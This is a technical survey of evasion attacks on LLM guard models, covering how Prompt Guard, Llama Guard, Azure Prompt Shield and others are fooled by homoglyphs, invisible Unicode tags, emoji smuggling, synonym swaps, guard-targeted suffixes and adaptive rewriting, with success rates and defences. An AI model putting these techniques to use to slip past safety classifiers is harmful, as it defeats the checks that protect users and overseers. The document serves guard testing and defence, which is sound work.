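# Evasion attacks on LLM guard models and safety classifiers

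## What guard models check and what it means to evade one

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the main language model in an application, that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers also call it a guardrail or a safety classifier. Some guards check for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others check for manipulation, mainly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text, often hidden in a web page or an email, that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a guard mislabel it at the time of use.

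The main model has usually had safety training of its own, but that training shapes the same network that answers the question. Without a guard, a jailbreak that defeats that network meets no further obstacle. A guard has different weights and a much narrower task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) uses the term "defence in depth" for the company's practice of training its models to respond safely and also running classifiers on inputs and outputs. Guards are also practical for a business that rents a model over the internet, because it cannot retrain the model but can put a guard in front of it and replace the guard a month later.

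### One request, two checks

Suppose a user gives an assistant a web page and asks for a summary. An input guard checks the user's message, and in many systems the page as well, before either reaches the model. If the guard flags nothing, the model writes its summary. An output guard then checks the summary, often along with the request, and the application either shows the summary or replaces it with a fixed refusal. Applications that let a model call tools need more checks, since a tool can return hostile text. Microsoft, for example, scans both user input and tool responses for hidden instructions.

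Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = M(x)$ for the model's answer, $g$ for a guard's score (higher means more likely unsafe) and $\tau$ for the threshold at which the guard flags a text. The system then returns

$$
S(x)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } g_{\text{in}}(x)<\tau_{\text{in}} \text{ and } g_{\text{out}}(x,y)<\tau_{\text{out}}\\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) defines evasion for a system with only an output guard, which returns a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score. If a system has both an input guard and an output guard, an attacker has to find a single text that scores low on the input guard, still makes sense to the model, and draws out a harmful answer that scores low on the output guard.

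### What each kind of guard reads

The smallest guards are text classifiers that output only a label. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, labels a plain string of text as benign or malicious. It reads at most 512 tokens (the word fragments into which a tokenizer splits text), so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to cut longer prompts into segments and scan each one. The security company Protect AI released two detectors of the same general type, in November 2023 and April 2024. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) points out that Protect AI did not train the later one to detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets past it is therefore little evidence of a flaw in the detector and mainly shows that it was a poor choice for that job.

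Dedicated jailbreak detectors respond largely to the form of an attack. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 guards and general-purpose models, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) put harmless requests inside jailbreak-style wrappers and counted the resulting prompts as harmless. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of them on average. The commercial Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Whether that is a failure depends on the application. A bank's help desk might want to block every such wrapper, but doing so would be unacceptable for a fiction-writing service.

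Larger guards are language models that answer a safety question. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, receives a template containing a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. It answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the template must omit the model's answer when the guard is checking a prompt, but must include the prompt as context when it is checking an answer. Checking an answer this way makes Llama Guard an exchange classifier (a guard that judges a response together with the prompt that produced it). Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how to get a numeric result by taking the probability of the reply's first token as the "unsafe" score, then applying a threshold.

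Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard belong to the same family. *Opir* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard has generative and classification variants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also describes a streaming variant, which checks each token as the guarded model writes it, so an application can stop a bad answer before it is finished.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the developer along with the content, and reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. Developers train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples without giving it the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they can change the rule by editing the policy. But it uses more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can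 still be more accurate.

Hosted guards run on the provider's machines. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which much of the research calls Azure Prompt Shield, reports whether it detected an attack, not a score. AI labs also run guards that outsiders cannot install. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out traffic in sensitive areas such as biology, then passes it to a slower internal model, Safety Reasoner. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect its own models, which is why Waibl and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

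Much of the attack literature tests guards that their makers have since replaced, so it matters which version a paper tested. In late 2026, Meta's documentation still lists Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 as its guards, on a site that also offers its newer Muse models. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer as modified to resist split-up tokens and inserted spaces, so a result against the first Prompt Guard may not carry over. OpenAI was still supplying policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in March, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Microsoft has moved its service into Foundry and, according to a notice on *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025), renamed the surrounding package Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark from August, used the 2024 ShieldGemma models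 with 2 and 9 billion parameters alongside newer guards such as YuFeng-XGuard.

### Why the guard and the model read differently

Evasion is possible because the guard and the model it protects are different networks that process the same string. The attacker wants an altered text that the model can interpret but the guard cannot. A text that neither can interpret does no harm, and the guard has a fair chance of catching one that both can interpret. Texts that only the model can interpret are common because of several ordinary engineering choices.

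A guard and the model it protects may use different tokenizers. If the guard's tokenizer splits a misspelled word into fragments the guard was not trained on, the guard may not recognise the word as harmful, while a large model recovers the meaning from context. Llama Guard 4 shares its tokenizer with the Llama 4 models, which removes this gap when it protects those models but not when it protects another developer's. Training data differ as well. *TRACE* lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma, on top of what its base model had already learned, and Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English, while many of the models it might protect answer in dozens of languages. Size also matters, because a classifier with 22 million parameters has little capacity to learn ciphers that a frontier model can often decode on request. A guard that reads 512 tokens at a time can also miss a harmful request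 whose parts look innocent separately.

Researchers mostly infer how much each of these factors matters from patterns of failure. For instance, Hackett and colleagues found that the same character changes fooled some detectors far more often than others. They attributed the difference to tokenizers and to how much adversarial text each detector was trained on, but they did not vary those factors one at a time.

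### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the guard's weights can compute which change to a text would lower its score fastest. Anyone can download Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard, so a tester should assume this level of access whenever the deployed guard has open weights and attackers might find out which one it is. An attacker who sees only the scores has less information but can still try small edits and keep those that lower the score. If the guard returns only verdicts, the attacker learns much less, because nearly all edits leave the verdict unchanged and the attacker can't tell which of them helped.

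In the most restricted setting, the attacker cannot query the guard directly and sees only whether the whole application answers or refuses, often without knowing which component refused. Attackers in this position usually develop the attack on another guard and hope it transfers to the hidden one.

Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" for different levels of access to the guard. Hackett and colleagues call a guard black-box if it returns only a label, and white-box if it reveals confidence scores. Mangaokar and colleagues let their black-box attacker see the guard's output probabilities. Two black-box success rates may therefore come from attackers with quite different amounts of information. Hackett and colleagues' definition suits testing better, because confidence scores let an attacker improve in small steps. The number of queries a study allowed also matters. Hackett and colleagues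 assumed no limit, but a commercial service could impose one.

### Misses, false positives and the threshold

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that a guard labels safe, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. For a guard that produces scores, both rates depend on the threshold. The following invented numbers are for a guard tested on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages.

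| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | Miss rate | Harmless messages flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 of 100 | 4% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 12 of 100 | 12% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |

A lower threshold also makes evasion harder, since an attacker must push the score further down. But harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones in most applications, so a threshold of 0.2 would produce too many false alarms. If one message in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 messages the guard set at 0.5 flags 88 harmful ones and about 3,000 harmless ones, or about 34 false alarms for every correct one. At 0.8 the ratio drops to about seven to one, but the guard misses 30 harmful messages instead of 12.

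Even before anyone attacks them, guards differ widely in how much harmful text they miss and how much harmless text they flag. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested five guards on unaltered text from public datasets. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 72.0% of the harmful items and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. The smallest Qwen3Guard missed 10.7% and flagged 27.8% when its middle label, "controversial", was counted as unsafe. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 37.7% of the harmful items, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 43.5%.

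Waibl and colleagues got much better results with a larger Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, which caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The model's size probably explains part of the gap, but the test sets probably explain more. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content for this test, whereas Kanwat deliberately included harmless prompts that guards tend to flag. A miss rate means little without its test set, and a tester needs both clear-cut and borderline text, drawn as far as possible from the application's own traffic.

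Baseline misses also distort attack figures. Kanwat measures attacks only on items that the guard flagged when unaltered, which is a sensible way to isolate the attack's effect. For ShieldGemma, though, any success rate then covers only the 28% of harmful items that the guard already caught and excludes the 72% that it missed without any attack.

### Three results under one name

"Attack success rate" is the share of attempts that succeed, but studies count at least three different events as success: the guard labels the altered text safe, the model still understands the altered text and complies, or the whole system, guards included, delivers a harmful answer.

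An attack's reported success rate depends on what is counted as success. In a hypothetical test, 80 of 100 altered prompts get past the input guard. The model gives harmful answers to 24 of those 80, and it either refuses the other 56 or misinterprets them because of the alterations. The output guard then blocks 18 of the 24 harmful answers, so six reach the user. One paper could truthfully report 80% success for this attack by counting prompts that pass the input guard, while another could report 6% by counting harmful answers that reach the user.

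Hackett and colleagues define success as the guard misclassifying a malicious sample as benign. Kanwat also measures success at the guard, but keeps the harmful request intact and readable. Mangaokar and colleagues report end-to-end success. The jailbreak tests in *BELLS-O* measure whether a guard flags a harmful request inside a jailbreak wrapper, regardless of whether the prompt would have worked on any particular model. A guard-level result can reveal a weakness in the guard, but only an end-to-end test shows whether anything harmful gets through as a result.

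The end-to-end figure also has a weakness, because it depends on someone deciding which answers were harmful. Studies produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually leave that decision to another model, called a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. One of the judges was Llama Guard 3, which many applications use as a guard. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. People rated the answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted 3 and above as harmful.

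On samples balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold did not fix this. A judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a measure that covers all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining judges did not help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

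The title oversells this slightly. People labelled only answers that one automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the easy cases, mostly flat refusals, never entered the sample. Judges would look better on everything a model writes. They would also have misses that this design cannot count. Still, flagged answers are exactly what an attack success rate adds up, and by the study's own counts people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

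The paper proposes correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If a study reports 80% and precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that retries a request with random character changes up to 10,000 times, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one. With thousands of retries, false alarms are more likely, and a single one is enough to record a success. The correction accounts only for false alarms, not for harmful answers that the judge missed.

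A tester can also look for several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. With 25% precision and independent errors, the chance that at least one of four flagged answers is actually harmful is $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure is probably lower. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the flagged answers. The judge should be a different model from the output guard. If one model does both jobs with the same threshold and the same input, it has already classified every answer that reaches the user as harmless, so the measured success rate is zero even if those answers are harmful.

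## Testing a guard with altered characters, encodings and words

Before altering any prompts, a tester should measure how many harmful ones the guard misses. These prompts should be new to the guard, because developers train guards on public collections of attacks, and a guard that does well on those may not do well on others.

### The baseline on unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public datasets, but 145 were new and mainly framed harmful requests as research or corporate business. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

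These accuracies cover harmful and harmless prompts together, and the proportions differ between the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything scores better on the public set without catching a larger share of attacks. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the study's other figures imply that it caught about 21% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its detection rate fell little, if at all. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard still shows a large drop, from about 91% to between 29% and 36%.

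Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data, but concedes that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder to label. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Without information about the company, a guard has little basis for flagging this request.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) isolated the effect of familiar data more cleanly. Fomin trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, where 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the score was 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5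 points. This may be partly because datasets have recognisable styles, since another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises one of these can infer the label.

Fomin's own probes showed that gap. For off-the-shelf guards, Fomin reports detection rates by type of attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections (those placed in material the model reads), and flagged 0.4% of harmless text. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks. Protect AI's second detector caught 8% of indirect injections, though Hackett and colleagues measured 84% for the same detector on a different set of injections. A tester who also trains or tunes a guard should hold back whole sources of prompts for testing, not a random sample from each.

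### Why altered text gets through

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many homoglyphs, which are characters that look the same but have different numbers, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Swapping one for the other leaves a word looking the same to a person, but a tokenizer produces different tokens. Zero-width characters are invisible and also break a word into unfamiliar pieces. Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot brought such tricks together in *Bad Characters* (2021). *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) lists the four kinds they covered as homoglyphs, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions.

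Those attacks were meant to escape a human reader's notice. Often nobody reads a prompt on its way to a guard, so an attacker can also alter the text visibly, provided the main model can still read it. In July 2024, Thomas Claburn reported in *The Register* that putting spaces between letters was enough to defeat Meta's first Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard 2 has a modified tokenizer meant to resist this kind of word splitting.

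*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that the newer version, Prompt Guard 2, caught 36.9% of ordinary injections and 32.4% of injections altered with digits, homoglyphs or zero-width characters. The alterations lowered detection only slightly, but the detector already missed most of the ordinary injections.

*Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025) offers an explanation of why splitting words works. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model has learned about that token. If a harmful word is a single token, a guard can learn to associate its vector with harm. Splitting the word produces fragments that also occur in many harmless words. Wei and colleagues split the words in 402 offensive phrases down the middle, and the rate at which four open guards flagged the phrases fell by 12% on average. They also used a separate small model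 to measure how far each split moved the vector. Larger shifts correlated with lower "unsafe" scores, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

An emoji inserted in a word splits the word and adds its own meaning. Llama Guard detected 81.3% of 1,432 harmful answers in their original form, 64.6% with split words, and 35.1% with emojis at positions chosen to change the embedding vectors most. The detection rate of ShieldLM, another open guard, fell from 78.4% to 3.0%, while that of GPT-4, prompted to act as a guard, rose from 96.2% to 98.2%.

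An attacker can't normally edit an answer before the output guard reads it. Wei and colleagues instead gave the main model an example full of emojis, which led it to use emojis in its own answers. Average detection across ten guards and general-purpose models fell from 62.4% to 50.4%. GPT-4's detection rate fell from 84.1% to 77.5%, although emojis had not lowered it on fixed answers. These results are weaker evidence than the test on fixed answers, because the main model wrote new answers, some of which may have been less harmful.

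Other techniques hide a whole message. Unicode's Tags block contains an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* reports that several frontier models have followed instructions written in these characters. Emoji smuggling encodes text in a long run of variation selectors, invisible characters that normally control how the preceding emoji looks. If a guard's tokenizer discards these invisible characters or its training never covered them, the guard can judge only the harmless visible text.

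Ciphers such as Morse code or ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, remove every recognisable word, but a large model can often still decode the text. Typos work much as splitting does. Synonyms, by contrast, keep every token an ordinary word, and they work when a guard relies too heavily on particular words.

### Six detectors and twenty techniques

Hackett and colleagues attacked six detectors with 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. The detectors were Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's first Prompt Guard, Protect AI's two versions, a detector from the company Vijil, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect. Their 12 character techniques were:

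- digits in place of letters, homoglyphs, accented vowels and full-width letters;
- zero-width characters, spaces, underlining and deleted characters;
- upside-down text and right-to-left text;
- text in Unicode tags and in emoji variation selectors.

They also used eight published word-level methods. Each method first ranks the words in a prompt by their influence on the guard's verdict, for instance by removing each word and checking how the score changes. It then alters the top-ranked words, checking the guard after each change. TextFooler, PWWS and Alzantot substitute words of similar meaning. BERT-Attack and BAE take replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit the context. DeepWordBug and Pruthi introduce misspellings, and TextBugger combines misspellings with substitutions.

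The table gives the share of malicious prompts that each detector missed, averaged over the techniques in each group. A dash marks a combination that Hackett and colleagues did not test.

| Detector | Injections, unaltered | Injections, characters | Injections, words | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, characters | Jailbreaks, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% | 0% | 91.7% | 35.6% |
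| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 51.4% | 24.4% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% | 10.3% | 60.2% | 13.0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 73.1% | 12.7% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% | – | – | – |
| NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 12.8% | 72.5% | 65.2% |

Going by the character column alone, Azure and Meta look about equally weak on injections, at 71.98% and 70.44%. But Azure was already missing about 41% of unaltered injections and Meta only 0.15%. Subtracting the baseline leaves about 31 points for Azure, 70 for Meta and 4 for Protect AI v2. With $m_0$ as the miss rate before alteration and $m_1$ as the rate after it, the share of previously caught prompts that now get through is

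$$
\frac{m_1-m_0}{1-m_0},
$$

assuming that prompts missed before are still missed. That gives 52% for Azure, 70% for Meta and 5% for Protect AI v2.

The subtraction is only approximate because the baseline percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650, the size of the set before Hackett and colleagues removed 174 jailbreaks. They attacked only the remaining 476 injections. Azure missed 267 of the 650. Depending on how many of those 267 were removed jailbreaks, its baseline on the 476 injections could be anywhere from 20% to 56%, and the effect of the alterations anywhere from 16 to 52 points. This uncertainty hardly matters for Meta, which missed one prompt in 650.

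Emoji smuggling fooled every detector every time, so the other 11 techniques must have had an average success rate of about 13% against Protect AI v2, which is oddly lower than its miss rate on unaltered prompts. The baseline may be wrong, or the detector may tend to flag anything that looks strange. Testing altered harmless prompts would have helped to show which, but Hackett and colleagues altered only malicious ones. Shire and Kim's figures give some support to the second explanation. In their tests, the same detector caught 85.8% of ordinary injections and 90.6% of altered ones, but it also flagged 45% of harmless, mostly security-related prompts in unusual formats.

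Among the character techniques, Unicode tags had the second-highest success rate on injections, after emoji smuggling. They succeeded on 90.15% of injections and 81.79% of jailbreaks. Right-to-left text succeeded on 78.69% of injections and 99.23% of jailbreaks, and replacing letters with digits succeeded on 81.18% and 94.62%. Homoglyphs, zero-width characters, accents, underlining and full-width letters averaged between 44% and 76%. Deleting characters was the least successful, at 26.82% on injections and 7.95% on jailbreaks.

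The detectors ranked differently against word changes. Word changes to injections barely affected Meta's detector, but Protect AI v2, the strongest against character changes, missed more than two thirds of the altered injections. A tester who tried only character changes or only word changes would have recommended the wrong detector for the other kind.

None of these figures measures how often an altered prompt still worked on the model behind the guard. Hackett and colleagues did some checks but acknowledge that they did not measure this rigorously. The omission matters because the most successful techniques were also among the most drastic. Even small word changes can alter the meaning of a request. In one published example, a demand for "sensitive" information about a patient became one for "specific" information, which is arguably less malicious.

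Because Azure returns only verdicts, Hackett and colleagues also ranked the words using Protect AI v2, which anyone can download, and sent the altered prompts to Azure. Seven of the eight methods did better on injections, with an average gain of about six percentage points. PWWS gained the most, rising from 61.34% to 71.64%. On jailbreaks, the paper reports relative improvements of up to 33%, which amounts to 12 successes out of 78 instead of 9. An open detector can evidently help with an attack on a closed one, though the evidence comes from a single pair of detectors.

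### Robustness that comes with false alarms

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, did test altered harmless text. They ran 15 models, mostly dedicated guards, on 100 plainly dangerous prompts and 100 harmless ones, and altered only the keywords in each. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the dangerous prompts when they were unaltered. When a prompt counted as missed if any of five kinds of typo got it through, the model missed 20%. By the same rule, it missed 30% (32% in the paper's table of results) with six disguises, such as removing vowels or swapping syllables. Any single kind of typo raised the miss rate to between 6% and 13%, which is closer to the rate to expect when an attacker tries only once.

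IBM's four Granite Guardian models seemed almost immune to these attacks, missing at most 5% of harmful prompts with the most effective kind of typo and 7% with the most effective disguise. But they also flagged between 7% and 62% of harmless prompts with typos, depending on the model and the kind of typo. When digits and symbols replaced letters, the models flagged at least 92% of harmless prompts. They had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger. That might suit an application whose users have no reason to use odd spellings, but many people make typos, especially in a second language.

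The models had the same problem with ciphers. Twelve of the 15 missed every dangerous prompt in at least one of three codes: ROT13, Morse, and numbers standing for letters. The other three also flagged nearly all harmless prompts in Morse and number codes, so their better detection rates do not show that they could read those codes.

Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the dangerous prompts by hand, using euphemisms and indirect phrasing but ordinary characters and spelling. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of these prompts, and the Granite models missed 3% to 9%.

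### What cleaning, decoding and retraining can fix

Normalization undoes many character changes before the text reaches the guard. Unicode defines four normal forms, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as procedures for combining or breaking up sequences of characters. One of them, NFKC, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "a", which is a different letter from the Latin "a" in Unicode, so developers need a separate table of lookalikes. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, uses such a table, then standardises punctuation, strips accents, deletes invisible format characters and collapses extra spaces.

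Cleaning works very well on the changes it covers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which also studied AI-text detectors, cleaning exactly restored 97% of documents with zero-width characters. It could not undo word substitutions, and its table of 47 pairs of lookalike characters altered 3% of documents that nobody had tampered with.

This kind of cleaning would not undo several of the techniques above. Collapsing extra spaces does not rejoin a word with a single space after every letter. Deleting direction marks does not put reversed text back in order. Variation selectors are not in Unicode's format character category, so a filter for that category misses them.

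If an application strips Unicode tags from the guard's copy of a message but sends the original to the model, the guard checks a clean message while the model reads the hidden one. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem when they had GPT-3.5 remove unnecessary symbols from a harmful answer before the guard checked it. The answer was a mixture of emojis and stray letters, and GPT-3.5 replaced it with a harmless sentence, which the guard passed. A system built this way would have shown the user the original answer. An application should either pass on exactly the text it checked or check both versions.

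Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends comparing the raw text with the normalized text. One simple way is to run the guard on both and block if either score reaches the threshold:

$$
\max\{g(x),\,g(n(x))\}\ge\tau,
$$

where $n(x)$ is the normalized text. This catches attacks that normalization reveals and keeps any that it would accidentally erase. It roughly doubles the guard's running cost, and the false-positive rate can't be lower than on either version alone. A large difference between the scores is also a useful warning sign. Synonyms and euphemisms produce no difference, because normalization leaves them as they are.

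Encoded text needs to be decoded before a guard checks it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, built a scanner for shopping agents that caught homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width text, but caught Base64 and URL encoding only if something decoded them first. Schwarz adds that a system should treat decoded text as untrusted until a classifier has checked it again. Decoding and rechecking works for standard encodings, but no fixed list of decoders will cover a code that an attacker invents and explains in the prompt. Applications that don't need encoded text can refuse it, but coding assistants regularly need to handle Base64.

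Training on altered text can teach a guard to catch the alterations its developers thought of. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on data that included digit substitutions, homoglyphs and zero-width characters, and these caught 97% to 99% of new prompts altered in the same ways. They did not test other kinds of alteration. The best of the three also flagged 31% of harmless public prompts on security-related topics. The altered training examples may not be the cause, since a plain keyword matcher flagged 23% of a larger set of such prompts, which suggests that security vocabulary alone can cause false alarms. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalizing the training data removed the altered examples a detector could learn from, so it recommends training on raw text and normalizing only at the time of use.

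Aggressive text cleaning mostly harms people who write in languages other than English. Stripping accents merges Vietnamese words that differ only in tone, and some methods also delete Hindi vowel signs. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character that a blanket filter would remove. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones garbles Russian. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) proposes separate rules for each script and a check for words that mix scripts. Mixed-script words are a better signal than the presence of Cyrillic, since a word half in Latin and half in Cyrillic is suspicious but an English brand name in a Russian sentence is not. Young, Bassani and Sanchez, and Shire and Kim all tested only in English, so their false-positive rates don't cover other languages. A tester whose application serves users of these languages should run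 harmless prompts in each one, with and without normalization, and compare how many the guard flags.

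## Testing a guard against attackers who search for its weaknesses

Most of the tests described so far alter texts in ways chosen in advance. A determined attacker instead keeps changing a text until a particular guard lets it through. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it was designed to target the specific defence being tested.

### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

A guard can have a good average on a fixed list of attacks and still miss one kind entirely. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a small prompt classifier's results on kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. At its default threshold, the classifier caught all 60 prompts containing nonsense strings and none of the 60 DrAttack prompts, which break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Its detection rate would be 50% on a list with equal numbers of each, and 90% on a list with nine nonsense-string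 prompts for every DrAttack prompt. An attacker who notices the difference will send only DrAttack prompts.

Some studies call a test adaptive even though the attack barely responds to the guard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its guard withstood two "adaptive" adversaries. One added standard injection patterns to existing jailbreaks. The other replaced words with synonyms until the prompts no longer resembled the guard's stored examples, which got more of them past the component that uses those examples. But neither adversary, as described, optimised prompts against the whole guard's final verdict.

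### Suffixes aimed at the guard

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a person, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. A program builds the suffix by searching for tokens that make the main model more likely to start a harmful answer. The usual search doesn't account for a guard, so a guard can often catch the attack.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these ordinary suffixes with suffixes also optimised to evade the guard. The attacker had full access to every guard and the same search budget for each. The main model was Llama 3 8B.

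| Guard | Ordinary suffixes caught | Suffixes optimised against the guard caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The paper gives a sample of 50 prompts for both columns, but 91.7% of 50 is not a whole number. The ordinary-suffix figures fit a sample of 300, which would be 50 prompts for each of the study's six main models. The two columns may cover different prompts, though this could hardly explain a fall from 91.7% to zero. A result of zero from 50 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 7%.

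Before the main model writes anything, LADE, the study's own detector, checks the probabilities the model assigns to 500 possible first tokens. It blocks the request if the pattern resembles those of known harmful requests. Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE held up better because an attacker has to change these probabilities while still getting a harmful answer from the same model. With a separate guard, the attacker can work on the guard and the main model more or less independently. The explanation is plausible, but the table covers only evasion, not how many of the evading prompts still drew a harmful answer.

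Lee and colleagues also tried to repair LADE by adding examples of prompts that had evaded it. On new prompts from the same attack, AutoDAN, detection rose from 42% to 93.5%, while false positives rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. Against a stronger suffix attack, the repaired LADE caught 48% and the original caught 24%, half its rate in the first adaptive test. The false-positive rate also depends on the main model. LADE flagged 1% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench with Llama 3 8B but 28% with Mistral 7B.

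An attacker doesn't always need the guard's weights. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested guards against TAP, an automated attack that rewrites its prompts using feedback from the main model and the guard. Prompt Guard let through 93% of these prompts.

### Detectors in front of an agent

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Four were prompt-injection detectors, which the team tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office and travel tasks. The fixed attack used AgentDojo's standard injection template. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the injection up to 800 times, using the detector's verdict and confidence score. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

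The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. "Ordinary tasks completed" is the share of the benchmark's legitimate tasks that the agent finished.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Google Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
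| Protect AI v2 | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard looks perfect when tested only on the fixed attack. It was still the best of the four detectors against the adaptive attack, but that attack succeeded 71% of the time, and the agent finished little more than half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without a detector. Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on either ordinary tasks or the attacker's success.

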